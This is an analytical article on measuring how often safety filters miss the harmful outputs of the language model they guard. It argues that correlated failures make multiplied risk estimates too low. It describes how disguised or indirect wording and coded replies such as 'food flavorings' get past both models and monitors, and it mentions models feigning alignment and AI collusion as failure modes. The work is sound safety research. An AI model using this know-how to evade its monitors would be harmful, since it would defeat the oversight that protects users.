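# Estimating how often a safety filter misses the harmful outputs of the model it guards

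## What is a filter's miss rate on the model's own failures?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon, but the training does not always work. Many companies that offer a language model to the public therefore add a safety filter, a separate classifier that scores how harmful a piece of text is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. When the filter flags a text, the user usually gets a refusal instead of an answer. Researchers also call the filter a guard model, a guardrail or a monitor. The language model that it screens is the guarded model.

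Many current filters are language models that their makers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta built its Llama Guard filters on its Llama models, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma. A filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks something harmless, and a miss lets something harmful through. How often a filter misses depends on the mixture of harmful texts it is given, and it may do well on one mixture and badly on another. An operator therefore needs to know the miss rate on the harmful texts that the operator's own model produces.

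### Where a filter reads

A prompt filter reads the user's request before the guarded model replies, and an output filter reads the reply. Some filters read the two together, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines the task of judging replies as deciding whether a response is unsafe given the prompt.

Some output filters don't receive the prompt, though. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment, to guard a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev filtered the prompts and checked some of the replies, and for the reply check it received only the reply.

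Whether a filter can catch a harmful output at all can depend on what the filter reads. Testers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, attacked their own safeguards and got the model to write "food flavorings" as a code for chemical reagents. A reply in that code looks harmless to a filter that hasn't read the request. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 post from Anthropic, describes a fix that replaces separate input and output filters with one "exchange" classifier, which reads each output in the context of its input. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. Other filters read the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text, and the definitions below apply to them unchanged.

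### The quantities

H means that the guarded model's output is harmful, and F means that the filter flags it. The reference judge is the person or model whose verdict on H counts in an evaluation. A failure is an output for which H holds, counted before the filter acts. A miss is a failure that the filter lets through.

| Quantity | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | P(H) | how often a prompt leads the guarded model to a harmful output |
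| Own-failure miss rate | P(not F given H) | the share of those failures that the filter lets through |
| Recall | P(F given H) | the share it catches, one minus the miss rate |
| Residual risk | P(H and not F) | how often a prompt ends in a harmful output that passes the filter |
| Benchmark miss rate | passed harmful items ÷ all harmful items | the miss rate on a fixed test set |

The first, second and fourth rows hang together by the product rule of probability:

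residual risk = P(H) × P(not F given H)

This holds without any assumptions. But using the benchmark miss rate as the second factor assumes that the model's failure gives no information about whether the filter will miss (the independence assumption).

The F in these formulas also depends on the filter's threshold, so a miss rate means little without the threshold at which it was measured. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised their prompt filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.765, false refusals fell from 27 to 10 out of 250 safe prompts, but the number of unsafe prompts that got an answer rose from 15 to 29 out of 200.

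Most papers report the benchmark version. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it as false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true positives, where a false negative is a bad item that the monitor passes and a true positive is one that it catches. Their 1,505 bad items include answers from an older dataset of human preferences, insecure code from synthetic datasets, and outputs that they elicited by planting misleading cues in the prompt. The collection is sensible for testing monitors, but no single model in use produces this mix of items.

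*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the quantity in question, but its formula for residual risk doesn't match its description. The paper describes residual risk as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, which is P(H and not F). The formula instead gives the probability of acceptance given that the content is harmful, P(not F given H), which leaves out the factor P(H). For a model that fails once in a thousand prompts, the formula's value is a thousand times larger than the probability described.

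The formula's other, less obvious gap is that it conditions only on content being harmful, without specifying which prompts came in or which model wrote the replies. In practice, the choice of test data determines both. Kuamr and colleagues used published attack collections, very long jailbreak prompts (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get around safety training), and exploits known to have worked on Claude, GPT and Llama models. Microsoft's Azure filter got an F1 score of 0.816 on one of these collections and 0.010 on another. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), so it isn't a miss rate, but such a large difference makes it hard to say what the filter's performance on "harmful content" would mean.

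### The population and the model belong in the formula

Let D be the population of prompts, with D(x) the share of prompt x in it, and let M(y given x) be the probability that the guarded model answers x with y. Let H(x,y) and F(x,y) equal 1 when the output is harmful and when the filter flags it, and 0 otherwise. Then

own-failure miss rate = Σ D(x) · M(y given x) · H(x,y) · (1 − F(x,y)) ÷ Σ D(x) · M(y given x) · H(x,y)

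where both sums run over all prompts and outputs. The bottom line adds up the failures, each weighted by how often it happens, and the top line adds up those that the filter passes. The mix that these weights describe is the failure distribution. D and M stand in both lines, so the ratio can move a long way while the filter's verdict on every single text stays the same.

A filter's miss rate on the model's own failures depends on which prompts the model fails on, as an example with two equally common harmful prompts shows. The guarded model answers prompt A harmfully half the time and always refuses prompt B. A prompt filter that flags B and passes A would have a 50 percent miss rate on a benchmark of the two prompts, but it misses 100 percent of the model's own failures because they all come from A. If the model instead failed on B and always refused A, the same filter would miss none of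 its failures.

The same problem is well known in medicine, where recall is called sensitivity. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, use the example of rheumatoid arthritis. Suppose 80 percent of people with the disease carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A test that detects the antibody perfectly then has a sensitivity of 80 percent for the disease. But in juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test catches a smaller share of the younger patients. Barton and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is not well defined for a test and a disease alone, so they define it for a test, a disease and a group of people.

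This is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) states that a test developed among people at high risk will typically have lower sensitivity among people at lower risk. A filter tuned on collections of attacks and then used on ordinary traffic is in a similar position, though the analogy doesn't provide an estimate of its miss rate.

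The choice of prompts alone can make a large difference to a filter's miss rate. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's counts allow a rough calculation if we treat any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the unfiltered model answered 349 prompts, and 2 of those still got an answer with the prompt filter in place, a miss rate of 0.6 percent. On the unsafe half of XSTest, which serves as a contrast to safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the unfiltered model answered 178 prompts, and 15 of those still got an answer with the filter, a miss rate of 8.4 percent. The filter, its threshold and the guarded model were the same in both cases.

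The guarded model matters too. The analogy with medicine fails here, because an operator can replace the model overnight and keep the same users and filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) took replies from eight models to the same 6,795 harmful queries and measured how often an output filter's verdict flipped when retrieved documents were added to the query in the filter's context. Replies from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest flips with two versions of Llama Guard but the most with another filter, GPT-oss-20B. The experiment measured flips, not misses, but if a filter's consistency depends on which model wrote the text, and in a way that differs between filters, its miss rate probably depends on the model too.

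### Where benchmark items come from

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from August 2026, is a careful example of ordinary filter testing. Its prompts come from two public datasets. The unsafe ones are from S-Eval, which covers nine categories of risk and applies ten attack strategies to its prompts, and the safe ones are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Sampling 1 percent from each group of prompts gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese.

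Four small models then wrote the replies. Two were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with their safety training intact, and the other two were copies of these edited to suppress refusals. Three larger models served as the reference judge, deciding by majority vote whether each prompt and each reply was unsafe. They judged 57 percent of the prompts and 45 percent of the final replies unsafe.

Wu and colleagues ran 18 filters over this material. Filters received only the prompt when judging prompts, and both the prompt and the reply when judging replies. The filter with the best balance on final replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14.8 percent of the safe ones.

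The 10.6 percent figure is the miss rate on harmful replies by four particular small models, two of them with their refusals removed, to prompts that come largely from a catalogue of attacks. It is a fair basis for ranking filters, but it doesn't directly measure the miss rate for an operator whose model still refuses and whose users mostly aren't attackers. The models without refusals presumably supply many harmful replies to blunt requests. An intact model would turn those requests down, so its failures include few replies of that sort.

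Wu and colleagues also scored the filters separately on text from the Qwen models and text from the Gemma models. On final replies, the larger ShieldGemma filter had an F1 score of 62 percent for Qwen text and 51 percent for Gemma text, while the oldest Llama Guard scored 31 percent for Qwen and 41 percent for Gemma. For several other filters, including YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the two scores differed by less than two points. F1 also depends on the share of unsafe items in each set of text, so these gaps don't convert directly into differences in miss rate, but some filters seem much more sensitive than others to which model wrote the text.

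### What the difference costs

Suppose a filter misses 5 of the 100 harmful items in a benchmark but 30 of 100 failures collected from the model it guards. This gap doesn't mean the filter is malfunctioning. The benchmark items are crude, and the guarded model has been trained to refuse most crude requests. The harmful requests it still answers are politely worded, and its replies contain hedges and disclaimers, a style the filter learned to associate with harmless text.

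If the model fails once per 1,000 prompts, the benchmark miss rate of 5% gives a residual risk of 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one prompt in 20,000. The own-failure miss rate of 30% gives 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. Over a million prompts, an operator who trusted the benchmark would expect 50 harmful outputs to reach users, but 300 would.

A larger benchmark of the same kind would not have helped. Ten thousand crude items would have pinned down the 5 percent very exactly.

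### Prompt filters need more care

With an output filter, F and H are both judgments on the same text. With a prompt filter, F is a judgment on the request, while H is about a reply that does not exist yet and never will if the filter blocks the request. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) distinguishes four cases: a harmless prompt that gets a harmless reply, and a harmful prompt that gets a refusal, a warning that cites the law, or a harmful reply. Only the harmful reply is a failure, but a prompt filter working as intended flags the harmful prompt in all three cases.

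Blocking a prompt that the model would have refused prevents no harm. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's AdvBench test, the prompt filter blocked 517 of 520 prompts. Without the filter, the model answered only 349 of the 520, and 2 of those still got an answer with the filter on, so the filter stopped 347 answers. The other 170 blocks, a third of the total, hit prompts that the model would have refused. Even 347 overstates the number of harmful answers stopped, because a hand check of 40 replies that the experiment had recorded as answers to harmful prompts found that 6 were safe.

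Prompt benchmarks give full credit for all 517. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, objects that a monitor's value depends on the model it protects and the traffic it sees. Karne computes recall only over the prompts that the model answers, and finds it lower there for every filter tested. This recall is close to one minus the own-failure miss rate, but it weights prompts differently. Karne drew eight replies per prompt and counted the prompt as answered if at least one complied. A prompt that the model complies with once in eight tries therefore counts as much as one it always complies with, while in the formula above it counts an eighth as much.

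Li and Zhan's four cases don't include the error in the other direction. A model can give a harmful reply to a harmless prompt, for instance by volunteering a dangerous dose in answer to an ordinary medical question. A filter that passes this question is correct on a prompt benchmark but counts as a miss under P(not F given H).

Either way, measuring a prompt filter's miss rate on the model's own failures requires letting the guarded model answer the blocked prompts too, out of users' sight, and giving those replies to the reference judge. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did the first part by storing the unfiltered model's reply to each of their 970 prompts before applying any filter. For most of the replies, they searched for stock refusal phrases instead of using a judge.

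## How wrong is a risk estimate that assumes independent failures?

Multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's average miss rate underestimates the residual risk if the filter does worse on the prompts where the model tends to fail. There is reason to expect this, because the same framing, such as a story or a professional pretext, may get a harmful question past both the model's training and the filter.

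### The error is a covariance

For a prompt x, let p(x) be the chance that the guarded model answers with a harmful output, and let q(x) be the chance that the filter misses such an output. The product p(x)q(x) is the chance that x leads to a harmful output that gets through. E denotes the average over the population of prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. The failure rate is E[p], the residual risk is E[pq], and the own-failure miss rate is E[pq] ÷ E[p].

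The covariance of p and q, written Cov(p,q), is E[pq] minus E[p] × E[q]. It is positive when the prompts that the model fails on more than average are also, on the whole, prompts where the filter misses more than average. Rearranging gives

residual risk = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p,q)

own-failure miss rate = E[q] + Cov(p,q) ÷ E[p]

Assuming independence sets the covariance to zero. The lower formula divides the covariance by the failure rate, so when a model seldom fails, even a tiny covariance can change the miss rate substantially.

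Suppose 90 percent of prompts are explicit and 10 percent are disguised.

| | Explicit | Disguised | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the model fails, p | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| Chance that the filter misses the failure, q | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.058 |
| Failures per million prompts | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Misses per million prompts | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |

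Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0059 × 0.058 = 0.00034, or 342 misses per million prompts. The true risk is 0.0020, or 2,018 misses per million, which is 5.9 times higher. The filter misses 34 percent of the model's failures rather than the 5.8 percent assumed. The average of q mostly reflects explicit prompts, which make up nine tenths of the traffic but only 15 percent of the failures.

The factor of 5.9 can be taken apart further:

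true risk ÷ multiplied estimate = 1 + r × (spread of p) × (spread of q)

Here r is the correlation between p and q across prompts, and "spread" means the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, r is 1, the spread of p is 2.5 and the spread of q is 2.0. The error is therefore large when failures are concentrated on a few prompts. Safety training probably concentrates them, because failures on crude requests are the easiest to train away.

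Suppose further training stops the model from answering explicit requests. The failure rate and the multiplied estimate both drop by 15 percent, but the true risk drops by less than 1 percent because almost none of it came from explicit requests. The own-failure miss rate rises from 34 to 40 percent, even though the filter has not changed.

Software-reliability theorists derived the same algebra in the 1980s. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled why independently written versions of a program fail together. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989).

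### From the benchmark rate to the own-failure rate

A benchmark doesn't report E[q] either, since its prompts and its harmful outputs usually come from elsewhere. Let b(x) be the chance that the filter misses the benchmark's harmful output to prompt x. Let E_B be an average over the benchmark's prompts and E_D an average over the operator's. The gap between the two miss rates then splits exactly:

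own-failure miss rate − benchmark miss rate = (E_B[q] − E_B[b]) + (E_D[q] − E_B[q]) + Cov_D(p,q) ÷ E_D[p]

The source term, E_B[q] − E_B[b], is the change from replacing the benchmark's outputs with the guarded model's own on the same prompts. The mix term, E_D[q] − E_B[q], is the change from switching the prompts from B to D while still using the guarded model's outputs. The covariance term then weights each prompt by how often the model fails on it.

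Suppose a benchmark contains only explicit requests, paired with harmful replies by another model, and the filter misses 1 percent of those replies. For the traffic in the table above, the source term adds 1.0 percentage point, the mix term 3.8 points and the covariance term 28.4 points, bringing the miss rate to 34.2 percent. Matching the benchmark's prompts exactly to the operator's traffic would remove the 3.8 points but not the 28.4.

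The terms can also nearly cancel. If the benchmark held only disguised requests, paired with the guarded model's own replies, its miss rate would be 40 percent. The mix term would be −34.2 points and the covariance term would still be +28.4, so the benchmark's miss rate would be within six points of the true rate. A test set full of attacks can therefore give a roughly correct miss rate for ordinary traffic, but only by luck.

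A separate experiment isolates each term:

| Term | Hold fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Source | the benchmark's prompts, each counted equally | who writes the harmful outputs |
| Mix | the guarded model as writer, each prompt counted equally | the prompts, from the benchmark's to the operator's |
| Covariance | the operator's prompts and the guarded model's outputs | the weights, from equal to proportional to p(x) |

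In the mix and covariance rows, "equally" means that prompts are drawn at random from the operator's traffic, so common prompts appear more often. The covariance experiment needs enough replies per prompt to estimate p(x), but no new verdicts from the filter. Karne computes recall only on the prompts that a model answers, which is a coarse version of the same reweighting.

In all three experiments, q(x) has no natural value for a prompt on which the model never fails, because the model has produced no failure to show the filter. Any value leaves the residual risk unchanged, because p(x) is zero, but the choice shifts E[q] and the covariance term by opposite amounts. An experimenter can supply a value using replies from a copy of the model with its refusals suppressed, like the edited copies in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. If the copy writes differently from the original, some of the source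 effect ends up in the covariance term. The source and mix terms also depend on whether the experimenter changes the prompts or the writer first, though their sum does not. Neither problem affects the own-failure miss rate.

Prompt filters are easier to handle because their verdict doesn't depend on the reply. The source term is therefore zero, and q(x) exists for every prompt.

### The same error written with phi

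Studies of stacked safeguards usually record, for each test item, only whether each safeguard erred. They then report phi, the correlation between two such yes-or-no records. If the two error rates are a and b, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity

P(both err) = a × b + phi × √(a(1−a) × b(1−b))

Multiplying the rates is the special case where phi is zero. The identity requires both safeguards to evaluate the same input, but as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the next layer's input.

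The identity also applies to a model behind a prompt filter, where a is the rate at which the model fails and b is the rate at which the filter lets prompts through. The term with phi then equals Cov(p,q). If the filter in the worked example is a prompt filter, phi is 0.094.

A correlation (phi) of only 0.094 goes with a risk 5.9 times the multiplied estimate. When both errors are rare, a × b is much smaller than the square root that multiplies phi. Here the square root is 52 times larger, so a phi of 0.02 would be enough to double the risk.

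Part of the reason phi looks so small is that it can't get anywhere near 1 here. If two safeguards err at different rates, one of them must sometimes err alone. For a no larger than b, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the ceiling as

largest possible phi = √(a(1−b) ÷ (b(1−a)))

With the example's rates, the maximum phi is 0.31, so 0.094 is 30 percent of the maximum. Yang reports phi both raw and divided by its maximum, which makes pairs with different error rates easier to compare. A phi close to zero doesn't establish independence. Yang found values near zero for four pairs of safeguards but, with 560 harmful test cases, could not rule out a meaningful association in any of them.

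If the two rates are all that an operator knows, probability theory gives only bounds:

larger of 0 and (a + b − 1) ≤ P(both err) ≤ smaller of a and b

In the example, the residual risk could be anywhere from 0, if the filter catches every failure, to 0.0059, if it misses them all. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.00034, but the two rates alone don't justify choosing it over any other value in the range. With more than two layers, the upper bound is the miss rate of the strongest layer.

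### When multiplying is correct, or too pessimistic

The covariance is zero if the filter misses the same share of failures on every prompt, or if the model fails equally often on every prompt. It can also be zero if both rates vary in unrelated ways. Two safeguards that work by very different means may come close to this. Yang paired a set of text-matching rules with a language-model judge, and both missed 1.3 percent of cases, close to the 1.4 percent expected from multiplying their separate miss rates.

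A negative covariance makes the multiplied estimate too high. The obvious way to get one is to train the filter on the guarded model's own failures. Suppose such a filter misses 2 percent of failures on disguised prompts but 10 percent of failures on explicit prompts, because it saw few of those in training. Its average q over prompts is 9.2 percent, and multiplying gives a residual risk of 0.00054. The true risk is 0.00019, about a third of that, and the own-failure miss rate is 3.2 percent. The filter in the table above had a lower average q, 5.8 percent, but this one lets through less than a tenth as much harm.

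*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes independent failures between redundant software versions as desirable, and negative dependence as better still, because one version is then especially unlikely to fail where the other is especially likely to. It also reports that experience has shown the assumption of independence to be untenable.

A filter can still be useful when the covariance is positive. The filter in the table stops 66 percent of the model's failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that, in general, a second safeguard lowers the risk whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. But when the covariance is positive, assuming independence overstates the size of the reduction.

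### Where published reasoning multiplies

Arguments for "defense in depth", which means stacking several imperfect protections, often multiply the protections' failure probabilities together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much the result depends on assuming that failures are independent. Ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 1 in 10 would all fail together with a probability of 1 in 10 billion if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, that probability would be 1 in 10, and nine of the ten techniques would add nothing.

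Much weaker dependence than that can still make the estimate far too low. Let x stand for the state of the world instead of a prompt, and suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a condition under which each technique fails with probability 0.9. Otherwise each fails with probability 0.011, so each technique's overall failure rate is still about 0.1. Even if the techniques fail independently given whether the condition holds, all ten fail together with probability 0.035, which is 350 million times the product of their overall failure rates.

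Dung and Mai then ask which failure conditions real techniques might share. They check seven methods of aligning AI systems against seven "failure modes", conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that a model learns early in training to feign good behavior. Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. All three are exposed to the same five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth, collusion between AI systems. Methods that depart further from current practice share fewer failure modes with these three.

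Dung and Mai identify possible sources of covariance but don't measure any. They call their analysis exploratory, and the table's entries are their own judgments. Some are questionable. For example, they write that iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. The table also gives no probabilities for shared entries, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate.

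Their practical advice does follow from the algebra, though. They argue that research should often favor a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. In the worked example, a filter that missed 30 percent of failures on every prompt would have five times the original filter's average miss rate, but it would leave a residual risk of 0.0018, slightly below the original's 0.0020.

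Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) multiply more carefully in their textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They assign each layer of a chatbot's defenses a separate detection rate for each kind of attack, then multiply the layers' miss rates within each kind. When a user types instructions meant to override the system's own, the model, the input filter and the output filter miss 40, 30 and 50 percent of attacks, so 6 percent get past all three. When the instructions are hidden in a retrieved document, the input filter barely helps, and 42 percent get past all three.

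Splitting the traffic into groups first removes the covariance that comes from differences between the groups. In the worked example, multiplying separately for explicit and disguised prompts and then adding the results gives exactly the right answer. Any covariance within each group remains. Darapaneni and colleagues say that their rates are illustrative and that the product rule can break when layers built from the same family of models fail on the same input, or when filters can't parse a language written in another script and so all miss harmful text in it.

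### An interpolation that doesn't hold up

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of defense for government chatbots and tries to correct the product for correlation. The example is an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Patil estimates that it gets past a semantic filter with probability 0.30, a tracker of the conversation's state with 0.15, an anomaly detector with 0.20 and a human reviewer with 0.05. The product is 0.00045, or 0.045 percent. A factor ρ between 0 and 1 then moves the estimate from that product towards the worst layer:

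corrected risk = (product)^(1−ρ) × (worst layer's bypass probability)^ρ

Patil's printed results don't follow from this formula.

| ρ | Printed by Patil | From the formula, with worst layer 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Choosing a different worst layer can't make the table correct, because the printed values at 0.3 and 0.5 would require that layer's bypass probability to exceed 1.

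The formula also gives impossible results. An attack that gets past all four layers must get past the human reviewer, so the combined risk can't exceed the reviewer's miss rate of 5 percent, however strongly the layers are correlated. The printed figure of 8.2 percent is above that limit. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 30 percent, the miss rate of the weakest layer, but full correlation would leave the risk at 5 percent, the miss rate of the strongest.

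Patil offers no data for the formula, calling it a "heuristic interpolation" common in reliability engineering and citing one book, James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). Patil also describes ρ as an estimate and leaves measuring the correlation between layers to future work. Yet the paper's claim that layering cuts successful attacks by one to two orders of magnitude, even with correlated failures, relies on these figures. Patil compares them with success rates above 90 percent, which other researchers obtained by adapting their attacks to a single defense, but the calculation assumes that attacks bypass even the weakest layer only 30 percent of the time.

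A second formula in the paper is meant to give an upper bound on the combined risk, based on how much information two layers share. It fails for two identical layers that each miss 10 percent. Their joint miss rate is 10 percent, but the formula gives a bound of 0.01 × e^0.09, or about 1.1 percent. The 0.09 is the square-root term from the phi identity. The identity adds this term to the product of the two miss rates, 0.01, which gives the correct 10 percent.

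Patil's own simulation allows a rough test of the interpolation. It ran simplified versions of four automated layers on 20 "hybrid" attacks, which combine several techniques. The layers missed 40, 30, 20 and 30 percent, so the full stack would miss 0.7 percent if their failures were independent. It missed 10 percent. That is only two attacks, but even the lower end of the paper's 95 percent interval, 3 percent, is about four times the independent estimate. The interpolation formula gives 10 percent when ρ is 0.65.

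The simulation also included 416 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The percentages imply that the semantic filter caught 295 of them, the anomaly detector caught 70, and the stack caught only 296, so the anomaly detector added at most one. If its catches had been independent of the semantic filter's, it would have added about 20. The misses overlap almost as much as they could, but the value of ρ that fits this result is only 0.12. That is far lower than the value for the hybrid attacks, where the overlap was weaker. So ρ doesn't measure how strongly the layers fail together, and a value fitted on one kind of attack is of little use for another.

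## Do filters miss more of what their own model gets wrong?

Karne most directly tested whether a filter tends to miss the prompts where its guarded model fails, by running seven prompt filters on requests that the model had either refused or answered. Recall was lower on the answered requests, by a factor ranging from barely above 1 to more than 6. There is less evidence on output filters, and it is less direct.

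### The same requests in three wordings

Karne started from 647 harmful requests in three public test sets: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. A language model rewrote each request to give three versions with the same aim. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells out the harm. In one example, the indirect version is a question about how a character in a story might exploit an elderly neighbour's finances, and the blunt version is a demand for a plan to rob an old lady.

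The guarded model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 340 of the requests in the indirect wording, 71 in the direct wording and 12 in the blunt wording. Four of the filters read only the text of the prompt. The other three read the guarded model's activations. Two of these are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations, and the third is Latent Guard, which compares the activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold so that the filter flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

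The table gives the results for the indirect wording. The recall figures are Karne's, and the miss rates and the last column are calculated from them.

| Filter | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio of recalls | Miss rate, all requests | Miss rate, answered requests | True risk ÷ multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 85% | 96% | 1.1 |
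| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 60% | 74% | 1.2 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 46% | 53% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 41% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 57% | 79% | 1.4 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 55% | 78% | 1.4 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 56% | 76% | 1.4 |

The last column divides the miss rate on answered requests by the miss rate on all requests. If each answered request counts as one failure, the true risk is this ratio times the product of the two separate rates.

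The two ratios rank the filters differently. Llama Guard 3 has by far the largest ratio of recalls, yet multiplying underestimates its risk by only about a tenth. It misses 85 percent of all the indirect requests, so it can't do much worse on the answered ones. Multiplying underestimates risk most for the three filters that read activations, because they do fairly well on refused requests, which raises their average recall.

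The factors are modest partly because all the requests in the table have the same kind of wording. If a third of the requests arrived in each wording instead, the true risk for the four text filters would be 1.6 to 2.7 times the multiplied estimate, because the indirect requests account for 340 of the 423 answers and most of the misses.

An operator who relied on a benchmark of blunt requests could be much further off. Llama Guard 3 misses 6 percent of the blunt requests and 96 percent of the answered indirect ones. If all the operator's harmful traffic were indirect, the benchmark would understate the miss rate by 90 percentage points, 79 from the mix of prompts and 11 from the covariance. It is unclear how much real traffic resembles the indirect versions, because a language model wrote nearly all of them on instruction.

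### Why the gap varies so much

On the same HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 3 did much worse on those Gemma answered than on those it refused, while WildGuard did only slightly worse. With the indirect wording, Gemma refused 77 requests and answered 91. Llama Guard 3 caught 22.1 percent of the refused requests and 2.2 percent of the answered ones, a ratio of 10. WildGuard caught 67.5 percent and 63.7 percent, a ratio of 1.1.

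Some of this contrast comes from dividing by a small number. The 2.2 percent is two requests out of 91, and a third catch would have lowered the ratio from 10 to under 7. In percentage points, the gaps are 20 for Llama Guard 3 and 4 for WildGuard, a real but less striking difference. With so few requests, the 4-point gap also has a 95 percent margin of roughly 14 points either way. WildGuard's gap was 17 points on the Aegis requests and 20 on those from StrongREJECT, so its small gap on HarmBench shouldn't count as evidence that its misses are independent of the model's failures.

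The ratio also depends on the filter's threshold. When Karne let the filters flag 10 percent of ordinary prompts instead of 0.1 percent, WildGuard's ratio of recalls on the indirect requests fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 6.7 to 3.1. Recalibrating on a different collection of ordinary prompts, with the flag rate still at 1 percent, raised Qwen3Guard's ratio from 2.1 to 5.0. The ratio, like a miss rate, therefore needs to be reported with its threshold and calibration data.

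Filters also differ in how much wording affects them. Llama Guard 3 flags 15 percent of the requests when they are worded indirectly and 94 percent when they are worded bluntly, while gpt-oss-safeguard flags 59 and 76 percent. gpt-oss-safeguard shares less of the model's weakness to indirect wording, which fits its small gap there.

Finally, changing the guarded model alone can change the gap. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The text filters' verdicts stayed the same, because they depend only on the prompt, but the ratios fell to between 1.0 and 3.4. A model that answers nearly everything fails on nearly the full set of prompts, which leaves little room for its failures to covary with the filter's misses. The lower ratio shouldn't reassure an operator, because such a model fails more often.

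### Does explicit wording explain it?

Karne's explanation is that the model and the filters both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes the model more likely to answer and the filters less likely to flag harm.

The rewriting experiment supports this well because it compares different wordings of the same request. Two human annotators checked 100 sets of three versions. One judged that the request stayed the same in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but had much more trouble telling the direct and blunt versions apart. The comparison between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the comparison between direct and blunt wording.

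The explicit and indirect requests differ in several ways, though. The rewriting model could soften a request with a euphemism, a hypothetical, a fictional frame or an innocent pretext, and the indirect versions are also the longest. The experiment shows that these differences together affect both the model and the filters, but not which of them matters.

Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's activations directly. The average difference between its activations on the blunt and indirect versions gives a direction that represents bluntness. Adding half of that difference to the activations for answered indirect requests, with the text unchanged, raised the share flagged from 26 to 91 percent. Adding the full difference raised it to 100 percent, while random changes of the same size left it at about 26 percent. A direction computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests worked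 nearly as well, raising the share to 96 percent. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to react to bluntness itself, although Karne tried this on only one filter.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Further training on 450 of the requests in their original wording raised Qwen3Guard's recall on answered indirect requests from 24 to 42 percent. Training on all three wordings of the same 450 raised it to 98 percent. The filter had not seen the test requests in any wording, so unfamiliar subjects can't account for most of the misses. Part of the gain came from flagging indirect wording itself, since the filter now also flagged 16 percent of harmless indirect requests. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training, those false alarms fell to 1.1 percent and recall fell to 89 percent.

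Wording doesn't explain everything, however. All the requests in the table above are indirect, and the judges' explicitness scores for them vary little (mean 3.3 out of 10, standard deviation 0.7), yet the filters still did worse on the ones that were answered. It is also unclear why gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 39 percent of the 71 directly worded requests that Gemma answered, against 78 percent of those Gemma refused, since all of these requests name the act plainly.

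The model and the filters may also treat the same requests as mild, whatever their wording. To check for this, Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text filters together caught indirect requests that the model refused more often than those it answered, by factors of 1.1 to 1.9. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the model answering requests in mild categories and refusing those in grave ones, but requests within a category can also differ in severity.

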